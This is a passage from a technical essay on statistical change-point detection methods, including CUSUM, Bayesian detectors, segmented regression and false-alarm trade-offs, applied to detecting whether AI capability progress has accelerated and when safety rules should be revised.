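| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a modest shift about four times faster than a Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a jump of three standard deviations, because one result is enough to trigger it. Sequential statistics are hardly needed for very large shifts and are most useful for changes that no single model release makes obvious.

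### What "fastest" means

Page arrived at CUSUM by intuition. To prove that it is the best detector, statisticians first had to define "best", because no detector is fastest for every possible change point. For example, an alarm that always sounds in month 10 has no delay if the change happens in month 10.

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging detectors by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay for the least favourable change point and the least favourable results before it. The best detector has the smallest worst-case delay among all those that meet a chosen minimum for the mean time to false alarm. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches this smallest delay as false alarms become rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM attains it exactly, for any required mean time to false alarm. Both proofs assume independent results and known distributions *f*₀ and *f*₁.

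Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that CUSUM's *W* can't be below zero when the change comes, and that any higher value puts it closer to the alarm threshold. The worst case is therefore a change before the first result, when *W* is zero, so simulating that one case gives the worst-case delay.

Lorden's criterion can look too pessimistic. Moshe Pollak suggested a milder one that averages over the earlier results instead of assuming the worst of them. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a later finding by Moustakides that Lorden's criterion fits an opponent who sees the data and picks the moment of the change, while Pollak's fits an opponent who knows only how well the detector performs. Neither opponent exists when a machine part wears out, but there is some case for using Lorden's criterion for AI, since companies decide when to release their models and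 can read the same public charts as everyone else.

Albert Shiryaev had taken a different route in the early 1960s by treating the change point as random, with probabilities known in advance. The aim is to minimise the average delay while capping the probability that the alarm comes before the change. In the standard version, the change has the same chance ρ of happening each month if it has not happened yet. Let *p* be the probability, given the results so far, that the change has already happened. Before the next result arrives, this rises to *q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)ρ. The new result then updates it by Bayes' rule:

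new *p* = *qL* / (*qL* + 1 − *q*), where *L* = *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*).

Shiryaev proved that the best detector raises an alarm when *p* reaches a fixed level.

With ρ at 1% a month, the eight results above put the probability that a change has occurred at 35% after month 7 and 50% after month 8. With ρ at 5%, the probabilities are 76% and 86%. A probability is easier to use in a decision than a CUSUM score, and the 50% shows that an alarm at *b* = 3 is far from proof. But people who disagree about whether AI progress is about to speed up will choose different values of ρ, and in a short series that choice can matter as much as the data. One fair way to report the result is to give it for several values of ρ, so readers can use the one closest to their own view.

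Letting ρ approach zero gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which needs no prior. It adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting month, whereas CUSUM uses only the month with the largest ratio.

### How long detection takes

The average score per result after the change has a name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) = ∫ *f*₁(*x*) log [*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)] d*x*.

*D* measures how much evidence a typical new result supplies. For a normal distribution whose mean moves by δ standard deviations, *D* = δ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 per result and a shift of half a standard deviation gives 0.125.

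After the change, *W* climbs by about *D* per result, so it takes roughly *b*/*D* results to reach the threshold. The threshold, in turn, depends on how rare false alarms should be. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio accumulated from any given starting month has an expected value of 1. It therefore has at most a 1 in *e*^*b* chance of ever reaching *e*^*b*, and the mean time to false alarm works out at *e*^*b* or more. Setting *b* to the logarithm of the desired mean time gives the basic law of the subject:

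detection delay ≈ log(mean time to false alarm) / *D*.

Xie and colleagues give the matching lower bound, due to Tze Leung Lai, which shows that no detector can do better than this, to a first approximation, as false alarms become rare.

Suppose a regulator gets one result a month and accepts one false alarm every 120 months on average. Since log 120 is 4.79, the law gives a delay of 4.79/0.5, or about 9.6 months, for a shift of one standard deviation, and 4.79/0.125, or about 38 months, for a shift of half a standard deviation. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds log 10 = 2.3 to the threshold, which lengthens the delay by about 4.6 months for the larger shift and 18 months for the smaller.

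These are large-sample approximations, and at 120 months the sample is not large. Exact figures rarely have a simple formula, as Polunchenko notes, but a good approximation has existed since 1985. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it for its simplicity. David Siegmund's formula for the average number of results to an alarm is

(e^(−2*md*) + 2*md* − 1) / (2*m*²), with *d* = *h* + 1.166.

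Here *m* is the average monthly drift of the sum and *h* is its alarm height, both in standard deviations of the results. The drift *m* is −δ/2 before the change and +δ/2 after it. The table compares the formula's values with those of the simple law.

| Shift | Mean time to false alarm | Delay by the simple law | Delay by Siegmund's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 120 months | 9.6 months | 6.4 months |
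| 1 standard deviation | 1,200 months | 14.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 120 months | 38 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 1,200 months | 57 months | 32 months |

The simple law overestimates the delay here because its threshold is higher than it needs to be. For the larger shift, a threshold of 4.79 produces a false alarm only about once in 63 years, while the threshold of 3 in the worked example already gives about one in ten years. Veeravalli and Banerjee found a similar overestimate when they simulated Shiryaev's detector for a shift of one standard deviation. With a 12% chance of a false alarm, a refined version of the law predicted a delay of 10.3 results, and the simulations gave 6.9. With a chance of about 6 in a million, the figures were 30.2 and 27.6. The simple law is more accurate about the delay added by making false alarms rarer. For the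 larger shift, it predicts that a tenfold reduction adds 4.6 months, and Siegmund's formula gives 4.4.

Even the shorter delays are long compared with the pace of AI progress. If time horizons double every 105 days, they grow 3.6-fold in 6.4 months and about 25-fold in 16. These delays are averages, and single runs vary. Xie and colleagues plot a simulated run in which the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 results. A threshold of 2 catches the change 60 results later. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but it causes a false alarm at result 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot another run with the same shift, in which Shiryaev's detector takes about 500 results to catch it.

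Because *D* depends on the square of the shift in standard deviations, reducing measurement noise shortens the delay more than lowering the alarm threshold does. Halving the noise turns a shift of half a standard deviation into a full one, which cuts the delay from 16 months to 6.4 without adding false alarms. Four independent results a month would have about the same effect, but four benchmarks run on the same models would help less because their errors are correlated.

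### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM needs *f*₁, the distribution after the change, but nobody knows in advance how large the next shift in AI capability will be. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual advice to choose the shift one wants to detect quickly and subtract half of it from each result. If the true shift is larger, CUSUM still works well. If it is exactly half the chosen size, the average score after the change is zero, and *W* reaches the threshold only through random variation. JMP's figure of 38 results for a shift of half a standard deviation is an example.

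The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) replaces the guess with an estimate from the data. For every possible starting month, it finds the shift that best fits the later results and computes the evidence for that shift, then takes the largest value across all starting months. With a known baseline and normally distributed noise, the evidence from the last *k* results is the square of their sum, divided by 2*k*. In the worked example, the last four results add up to 5.2, which gives 5.2²/8 = 3.4. No other *k* gives a larger value, so the method correctly places the change between months 4 and 5. It estimates the size of the shift at 5.2/4 = 1.3 standard deviations.

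Because the GLR searches over shift sizes, its score can never be lower than the CUSUM score on the same data, so it needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. Lorden showed that the effect of this higher threshold becomes negligible as false alarms become very rare, and the delay then follows the same law as if the size of the shift had been known. Engineers' main complaint is that the GLR has no simple monthly update and must be recomputed over the whole record, but that hardly matters for a few dozen model releases. A related method averages the evidence over many possible shifts, with weights chosen beforehand, instead of using only the shift that fits best.

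The simpler procedure can also be worth keeping. Veeravalli and Banerjee discuss "robust" detectors, which apply it to the hardest pair of distributions that the user still wants to tell apart. For some shifts, these detect changes considerably faster than the GLR, provided moderately frequent false alarms are tolerable. A safety rule often determines how large a change the detector must catch. If the rule's testing interval is too long only once progress is 50% faster than assumed, the detector can be designed for that change and need not be sensitive to smaller ones. A faster trend needs a different *f*₁ from the fixed shift used here, because the gap from the baseline widens every month.

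### Guarantees that need fewer assumptions

The baseline is also uncertain because the results may not follow a normal curve or be independent. If one month's deviation tends to carry over into the next, high results come in runs, and CUSUM counts each run as several separate pieces of evidence. The standard repair, which Xie and colleagues describe, is to score each result against a prediction from earlier results. This restores control of false alarms but not the lost information. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months, a lasting shift of one standard deviation moves each score by only 0.58 standard deviations. By the simple law, the delay triples from 9.6 months to about 29.

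Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, limit false alarms without fully specifying the baseline distribution. Their method is like a series of bets. Each month, a gambler stakes one new dollar on a change having just begun and keeps betting all earlier stakes and winnings. As long as nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds the number of new dollars staked. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 120 dollars, the gambler must have staked at least 120 new dollars on average, so the mean time to false alarm is at least 120 months.

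A non-negative running score *M* is an e-detector if, when no change has occurred, the expected value of *M* at τ is at most the expected value of τ for any rule that stops at a time τ. Raising an alarm when *M* ≥ 1/α guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 1/α. This guarantee is exact and does not depend on false alarms being rare.

For the monthly example, one suitable score is *M*(*t*) = *e*^(*x* − 0.5) × (*M*(*t* − 1) + 1), starting from zero. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure again, but its guarantee no longer requires a normal curve. It requires only that, whatever has happened so far, the next result has an expected value no higher than the baseline and fluctuates no more wildly than a normal curve with the assumed standard deviation. On the eight results, *M* rises to 51 in month 7 and 94 in month 8. This is still below 120, so there is no alarm yet, although a ninth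 result of 0.8 would cause one. CUSUM with *b* = 3 had already raised its alarm, but its false-alarm rate depends on the results following a normal curve.

Shin and colleagues tested their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose point margins are whole numbers with a changing average and spread. They defined the baseline as an average margin of −1 or worse, meaning a losing team, and looked for a rise above +1. The only other assumption was that no game would end with a margin of more than 80 points. They required the average time to a false alarm to be at least 1,000 games, which is over ten regular seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

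By then the detector had data from several hundred games, far more than the number of frontier models released in a year. Even with weak assumptions, the guarantee in the monthly example fails if a high month makes another high month likely, because the bets then favour the gambler, unless the score allows for this dependence. None of these detectors can distinguish a change in AI from a change in how testers measure it.

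### Limiting false alarms over a fixed period

Xie and colleagues note that the waiting time to a false alarm is roughly exponential, so a detector that averages one false alarm every 120 months has about a 63% chance of at least one in ten years. A regulator who would find even one false alarm damaging may prefer to cap that probability directly.

Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, study this version of the problem and replace the average delay with "latency". If the tolerated chance of a late alarm is 5%, the latency is the number of results within which the detector catches a change at least 95% of the time, whenever the change occurs. This bound is often more useful for planning safeguards than an average, which can hide a few very long delays.

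With a fixed threshold, the probability that CUSUM raises a false alarm approaches 1 as the period lengthens. Huang and Veeravalli therefore raise the threshold in proportion to the logarithm of time. They prove that this keeps the probability of a false alarm below the cap however long the period is, and that the latency grows only with the logarithm of the period. No detector can make the latency grow more slowly.

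With monthly data, the cap still adds months to the detection delay. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, one version of their formula gives a threshold of 7.7 in month 12 and 10.5 in month 120. Under the simple law, these thresholds mean delays of about 15 and 21 months for a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 9.6 months if the detector is allowed an average of one false alarm per 120 months. A regulator who knows that the rule will expire after ten years can use a constant threshold of log(120/0.05), or 7.8, which gives a delay of about 16 months. A fixed review date thus makes detection somewhat faster, because the detector doesn't have to guard against false alarms after the rule expires.

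Huang and Veeravalli also prove a version for when the means before and after the change are both unknown, using a GLR that compares the mean of the earlier results with the mean of the later ones. Their simulations cover 5,000 to 100,000 results, and the formulas suit series of that length. For 120 monthly results and a 5% cap, the prescribed threshold is about 50. A shift of one standard deviation halfway through would raise the score to only about 15, so the detector would almost certainly miss it. The delay guarantee requires more than 400 months of results before the change. Huang and Veeravalli acknowledge that their delay bound for this detector is quite loose, and a threshold set by simulation could be much lower. As published, though, the guarantee has no practical use for a series as short as the record of frontier AI models.

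## Detecting a faster trend from a handful of model releases

A faster trend moves further from the baseline with each release, so later releases are much stronger evidence than earlier ones, whereas after a fixed shift every result counts equally. Only a few models a year set a new record, but the stronger evidence from later releases partly makes up for this shortage of data.

Suppose releases come at regular intervals and their scores scatter around the trend in a normal curve. Let *s* be the extra slope, measured as the number of standard deviations by which the faster trend pulls away from the baseline between one release and the next. The *k*-th release after the change lies *ks* standard deviations above the baseline on average. By the same formula as for a fixed shift, it supplies *k*²*s*²/2 units of evidence. The total after *n* releases is

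(*s*²/2) × (1² + 2² + … + *n*²) = *s*²*n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/12,

or roughly *s*²*n*³/6. Evidence for a slope change therefore grows roughly with the cube of elapsed time, and the total reaches an alarm threshold *b* after about (6*b*/*s*²)^(1/3) releases. Halving the extra slope lengthens the wait by about 59%. Halving a fixed shift would quadruple it.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds the same cube in a different problem. An observer times the arrival of research ideas and must decide, once, whether they come at a steady rate or each one raises the rate of the next by a fixed proportion. Even if the observer knows the starting rate and when any acceleration would have begun, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect every acceleration, because a small enough one looks the same as none. Li and colleagues also warn that their error rates hold for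 a single decision, not for a test repeated after every idea.

### A doubled slope and a milder one

This example assumes a baseline of 14 index points a year, one release a quarter, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. These figures are close to the real ones. In data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had gained 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024. The 13 models that set a record in that period scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The newest, Claude Fable 5, has a score with a 90% interval of about 3 points either way, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2 points.

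At the baseline pace, scores rise 3.5 points a quarter. If the slope doubles, the gap above the baseline trend grows by 3.5 points, or 1.75 standard deviations, with each release. If it becomes 1.4 times as steep, the gap grows by 1.4 points, or 0.7 standard deviations, with each release. Allowing one false alarm per 40 quarters on average sets the threshold at log 40, or 3.7.

| Releases since the change | Doubled slope: average gap | Doubled slope: total evidence | 1.4-fold slope: average gap | 1.4-fold slope: total evidence |
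|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 1.5 | 1.4 points | 0.2 |
| 2 | 7.0 points | 7.7 | 2.8 points | 1.2 |
| 3 | 10.5 points | 21.4 | 4.2 points | 3.4 |
| 4 | 14.0 points | 45.9 | 5.6 points | 7.4 |

On average, a doubled slope should take about two releases to detect, and a 1.4-fold slope about four. With so few results, the actual number depends partly on luck. The evidence for a doubled slope passes the threshold at the first release about one time in nine and by the second about five times in six.

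Record-setting reasoning models have actually come every seven or eight weeks. If their errors were independent, the extra releases would shorten the wait to detect a faster trend by only about a sixth, because the wait depends on the cube root of the release rate. But many of these models are closely related, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so their errors are probably correlated.

### What lengthens the wait

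The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the baseline, but in practice it has to be estimated from earlier releases. With eight quarterly releases and noise of 2 points, the estimated slope has a standard error of 1.2 points a year. If the next few scores are high, the analyst can't tell at first whether the trend has changed or the old estimate was too low. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that in their own problem an unknown baseline raises the number of ideas needed by a factor of about 1.59.

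Noise may also be correlated from one release to the next, for instance because successive models do unusually well on the same benchmark. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring releases hardly matters in this example when the baseline is known, because the gap soon outgrows the noise. It matters much more when the analyst must also estimate the baseline, because correlated errors drift up or down for several releases and can look like a mild change of slope.

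A one-off jump is also hard to distinguish from a faster trend, because the first release after either change lies above the baseline. To rule out a jump, the analyst has to ignore how far the new models are above the baseline and test only whether the gap keeps growing. This leaves about a quarter of the evidence when there are many releases, and less when there are few.

The table shows how many quarterly releases it takes for the average evidence to reach 3.7 under each combination. Where the analyst estimates the baseline, they use the eight releases before the change.

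| Conditions | Doubled slope | 1.4-fold slope |
|---|---|---|
| Known baseline, independent noise | 2 | 4 |
| Known baseline, correlated noise | 2 | 4 |
| Known baseline, jump also possible | 4 | 6 |
| Estimated baseline | 3 | 7 |
| Estimated baseline, correlated noise | 3 | 11 |
| Estimated baseline, correlated noise, jump also possible | 4 | 11 |

Even with all three complications, a doubling of the slope should be detectable within a year. An increase to 1.4 times the old slope can take nearly three years to detect, long enough for test designers to have replaced most of the benchmarks. The real waits would be somewhat longer, because the calculation assumes the analyst knows when the change might have happened and how large it would be.

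### Live detection in practice

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule for detecting a much larger change as it happens, in which progress runs at five times its trend for at least three months. They take a company's latest frontier model and one released at least three months earlier, divide the gain in score by the time between the two releases, and compare the result with the baseline slope.

Using only two scores is simple but noisy. In the worked example, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, while the baseline gain over three months is 3.5 points. If the trend had not changed, the slope ratio would average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A ratio of 5 is so far above 1 that false alarms would be very rare. A regulator using the same method with a threshold of 2 would raise a false alarm in about one of every nine quarters.

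Anterola and colleagues also insist on fitting the baseline to a fixed period, such as 2024 or 2018 to 2024. If analysts kept refitting it to recent data, a steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the latest slope, and the ratio might never look unusual, even after progress had become many times faster.

Ho and colleagues tested a live detector on simulated data. They generated 30 benchmarks and about 60 models a year over a decade, scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and doubled the rate of improvement in ability from 2027. The detector estimated the models' abilities from their scores, fit a line with one bend to the best models, and raised an alarm if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it passed a set level. With moderate noise, it caught the doubling within two to three months when all models sped up.

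But the detector also gave many false alarms. It reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The simulations also included more data than was available in practice. Epoch later assembled four years of scores covering 149 models, or about 37 a year.

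Noise affected the simulated detector more than anything else. Raising it eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 4 (8^(2/3)) that the cube law predicts. The law also predicts that a fourfold acceleration should take about half as long to detect as a doubling, but in the simulation it took only slightly less time.

On real data, the same procedure found a break in April 2024 and a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the alarm level of 2. Setting the alarm level at the size of the change one wants to catch makes that change easy to miss. If the rate of progress really doubles, random error will put the estimated ratio below 2 about half the time.

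Slowdowns are also hard to detect from records alone. A series of records gains no new points during a pause, so a detector that waits for the next record can't register the pause while it lasts. Epoch's data, downloaded on 1 September 2026, contain no record after Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 on 9 June. By the download date, the trend line had risen to 165, though that gap is within the normal scatter.

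### Looking back for a break

A live detector has to judge a change from the first few releases after it. An analyst looking back has releases on both sides of a possible break and needs to decide only once. The usual tool is segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a break date τ:

score = *a* + *bt* + *c* max(0, *t* − τ).

The slope is *b* before the break and *b* + *c* after it. The analyst tries many values of the break date τ, fits the other parameters by least squares for each one, and keeps the date with the smallest squared error. Epoch AI did this for the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates but left out the earliest and latest tenths of the range, where too few points remain on one side to fit a slope. The method therefore cannot find a very recent break.

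Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst needs a way to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each number the model has to estimate:

BIC = *n* log(RSS/*n*) + *p* log *n*,

up to a constant. Here *n* is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and *p* is the number of estimated quantities. Lower is better. For Epoch's 17 points, each extra quantity costs log 17, or 2.8. The bend adds two quantities but improves the fit by more than their cost, and BIC falls from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means that the data favour the bend by 5.7 to 1. Someone who had thought a single line four times as likely beforehand would end up at only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break.

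BIC treats the break date like any other estimated quantity, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Random scatter always makes a series appear to bend at some date, and the search picks the date where the bend looks strongest. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) show how much this can matter in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI designs machine-learning experiments. They had 17 frontier models direct experiments and compared them with human experts. They fitted separate lines before and after each possible break date and computed an F-statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one. They then ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no break to learn how large the best F-statistic gets by chance.

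One of their two measures, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing a model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. Its largest F-statistic was 26.5, on 11 December 2025, and fewer than one in a thousand artificial series had one as large. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months afterwards. The other measure, the quality of the final result, had its largest F-statistic, 7.2, on the same date. Jaffe and Sherburn reported no break in this measure because 12% of the artificial series had an F-statistic at least that large, though 7.2 would have been significant at the 1% level if they had chosen the date in advance.

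Choosing the date from the data also makes the new slope less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn held the date fixed, the 95% interval for the new doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months. When they searched for the date again in each resampled dataset, it widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months.

Epoch also resampled its data, and a trend with a bend scored better on BIC than a single line about 80% of the time. This shows that the finding does not depend on one or two models. Resampling does not measure how often a series without a break would produce an equally convincing bend, but the artificial series in *TasteVal* do.

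### The 2024 break

Epoch dated the break to 8 April 2024. Before then, the record score rose by 8.3 points per year, and afterwards it rose by 15.5, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the data support some acceleration but leave its size uncertain. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Taken literally, that interval rules out reasoning models as the cause, because OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. But the interval depends on the assumption that the two trend lines meet. Epoch's later analysis, with data to September 2026, fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and reasoning models gained 14. The reasoning line begins on 12 September 2024, already 4.7 points above the other, which equals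 about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. Extended backwards, it meets the other line in early February 2024. If a method allows no jump, it can only fit those 4.7 points by starting the faster trend earlier, which could explain why Epoch's first fit put the break months before any reasoning model existed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability. The curves were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen smoothly. Epoch judged them by expanding-window cross-validation, which meant fitting each curve to only the earliest releases, measuring how well it predicted the next six months, adding one release, and repeating. This is a fairer test than closeness of fit because a curve that merely follows the quirks of past data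 will predict badly.

Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across all three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from the data whether progress changed pace once or has been speeding up continuously. Cross-validation also does not remove all hindsight, because Epoch chose its candidate curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known to separate them from other models.

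The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. A single straight line predicted these results best. This may be because companies had not directed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work, or because only about a year of WeirdML results came before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

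Epoch's first analysis also found a 40% acceleration in time horizons, dated to October 2024. This matches the 1.4-fold increase in slope in the worked example, so it is close to the smallest change that a few years of releases can show. Nguyen and Fithian found that time horizons are easier to lengthen between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's estimates rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so growth in the year and a half before the break was in this easier range, while most growth since then has been above it. The acceleration was therefore probably larger than it looks.

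The faster pace could still be temporary. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, and suggests that gains from reasoning may soon level off. While reasoning is improving quickly, scores would look much the same under this account as under a lasting change in slope. Epoch's reasoning line was still straight in June 2026, 21 months after it began, which counts against an early plateau but doesn't rule out a later one.

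### From the break to the announcement

In its original time-horizon paper, published in March 2025, METR already noted a possible change during 2024. Ho and colleagues describe this change as a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 4. Researchers reported the other breaks much later.

| Series | Date of the break | Date of the report | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, METR's original paper | During 2024 | March 2025 | Up to 14 months |
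| Ability scores, Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | December 2025 | 20 months |
| ECI, Epoch's fit with one bend | April 2024 | Mid-December 2025 or later | At least 20 months |
| Time horizons, Epoch's fit with one bend | October 2024 | Mid-December 2025 or later | At least 14 months |
| ECI, time horizons and mathematics, Epoch's separate lines | September 2024 | April 2026 | 19 months |
| Compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn | December 2025 | October 2026 | 10 months |

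None of these reports came from a detector that was already running, so the delays include the time it took to build the measure and decide to look. But some of the delay was unavoidable. Jaffe and Sherburn's method required at least three models on each side of a break, so it could not have found the December 2025 break before March 2026.

A detector running continuously could have raised an alarm in 2024 if it had had the scores Epoch has now. OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December of that year, scores 142.7, while the trend line for non-reasoning models gives 134.3 for that date. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 8.4-point difference is more than four standard deviations. This calculation overstates how well a detector would have worked at the time, because Epoch fitted the line to models released as late as February 2025 and computed the scores in 2026. The result also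 depends on the choice of baseline. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's scores only slightly.

An alarm in December 2024 also would not have shown whether progress had jumped once or changed pace. In the worked example, it takes four releases to tell a doubled slope from a jump. The fourth record-setting reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, was released on 16 April 2025, exactly a year before Epoch published its comparison of the eight curves.

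## Weighing false alarms against late detection

Making false alarms rarer lengthens the detection delay by a predictable amount. Whether the longer delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so two people can agree about the data and still want different alarm thresholds.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a company has to decide today, once and for all, whether to revise a safety rule. Let *p* be the probability that a regime shift has occurred, *F* the cost of a needless revision, and *D* the cost of missing a real shift. Revising wastes *F* if nothing has changed, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving the rule alone has an expected cost of *pD*. Revising is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pD*, which rearranges to

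*p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*).

If *D* is ten times *F*, the company should revise its policy once the probability of a shift exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Most revisions made near that threshold will be needless, but ten needless revisions do no more harm than one missed shift.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold probability as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not. A person's choice of threshold therefore implies how they weigh the two errors. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that treating patients at a 5% risk implies that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. By the same arithmetic,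 an official who wants to be 95% sure before tightening a safety rule is judging a needless revision to be 19 times worse than a missed shift, a ratio that few people who ask for 95% confidence would defend.

*D* should include only the harm that a revision would prevent, minus any losses from the revision itself. An accurate alarm has no value if the response to it does not help. *RESCUE* (2026) shows this with monitors that watch AI-controlled robots for signs of failure. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks of detection and timing, but none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on their alarms led to lower losses than never intervening. Changing the response to the same alarm sometimes improved the outcome.

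### When to wait for more data

The cost-ratio rule assumes that no more information is coming, but a company that tracks AI progress gets new results every few weeks and can wait for the next results before deciding.

To include this option, let *c* be the cost of one more month under an outdated rule. Shiryaev's approach, which treats the change point as random, then looks for the alarm that minimises

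*F* × (probability of a false alarm) + *c* × (average detection delay).

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the same formula divided through by *F*. The best detector still raises its alarm when the probability of a change reaches a fixed threshold, but that threshold is no longer *F*/(*F* + *D*).

Suppose a needless revision does as much harm as ten months under an outdated rule (*F* = 10*c*), and never responding to a real shift does ten times as much harm as a needless revision. If the company can decide only once, it should act when the probability of a shift, *p*, exceeds 9%. If instead it will learn the truth for certain next month, the harm from waiting is at most *c*, and only if the shift is real, so acting now is better only when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *c*), which is 91%. Real results are noisy and fall between these extremes. For monthly results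 that rise by one standard deviation after a shift, with a 1% chance of a shift each month, the best threshold is a little over 40%.

In the earlier example of eight monthly results, with a change between months 4 and 5, a 9% alarm level gives an alarm in month 6 and a 40% level gives one in month 8. The lower level is two months faster but sensitive to the assumed chance of a change. If the analyst had put that chance at 5% a month, the high reading in month 2 would have raised the probability that a change had occurred to 19%, causing a false alarm at the 9% level.

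Irreversible harm reduces the value of waiting. If most of the damage happens in the first month and nobody can undo it, *c* is nearly as large as *D*. The probability of a regime shift needed to justify acting now then falls from 91% back towards 9%, even if we will know next month whether the shift is real.

Revisions can be hard to reverse too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a policy's unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait, while permanent damage is a reason to act early. In his basic model, the damage from a pollutant drifts unpredictably, and society should adopt a costly policy only when the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. The number γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the damage fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4%, yearly fluctuations of 20%,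 and no trend, γ is 2, so the damage must reach twice the ordinary cost-benefit level.

Economists disagree about whether sunk costs and political inflexibility usually outweigh irreversible environmental damage. Sims writes that they often do. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports the opposite for realistic climate models, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and some tipping points may be near. The answer depends on whether people learn faster than permanent damage occurs. For AI, this varies from rule to rule, because a developer can reverse a delayed release in a day but cannot recall published model weights.

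Waiting for more evidence lets the technology move ahead if the regulator is the one waiting, but holds it back if the developer is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that can't be scaled back and whose dangers become clearer partly through use and partly with time. It proves that a cap on how far a firm may scale up in each period, adjusted as the regulator learns more, gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but delays the benefits. Because the cap depends on what the regulator believes, a regulator who notices a regime shift late will also adjust the cap late.

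### What each error costs

The most visible harm from a false alarm is needless restriction. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that people who propose AI rules often overlook the harm those rules do. It gives the example of a Chinese measure on generative AI that set a standard no provider could meet. It predicts that chatbots will apologise instead of giving users the answers they wanted.

False alarms also reduce trust in the detector. Suppose a real shift happens every five years on average and the detector gives one false alarm a year. Then five in six alarms are false, even if the detector never misses a shift. Staff who learn this may stop treating alarms as urgent, and this alarm fatigue delays their response to a real shift. *F* is therefore probably higher for the fifth false alarm in a row than for the first, and past some point a more sensitive detector leads to a slower response.

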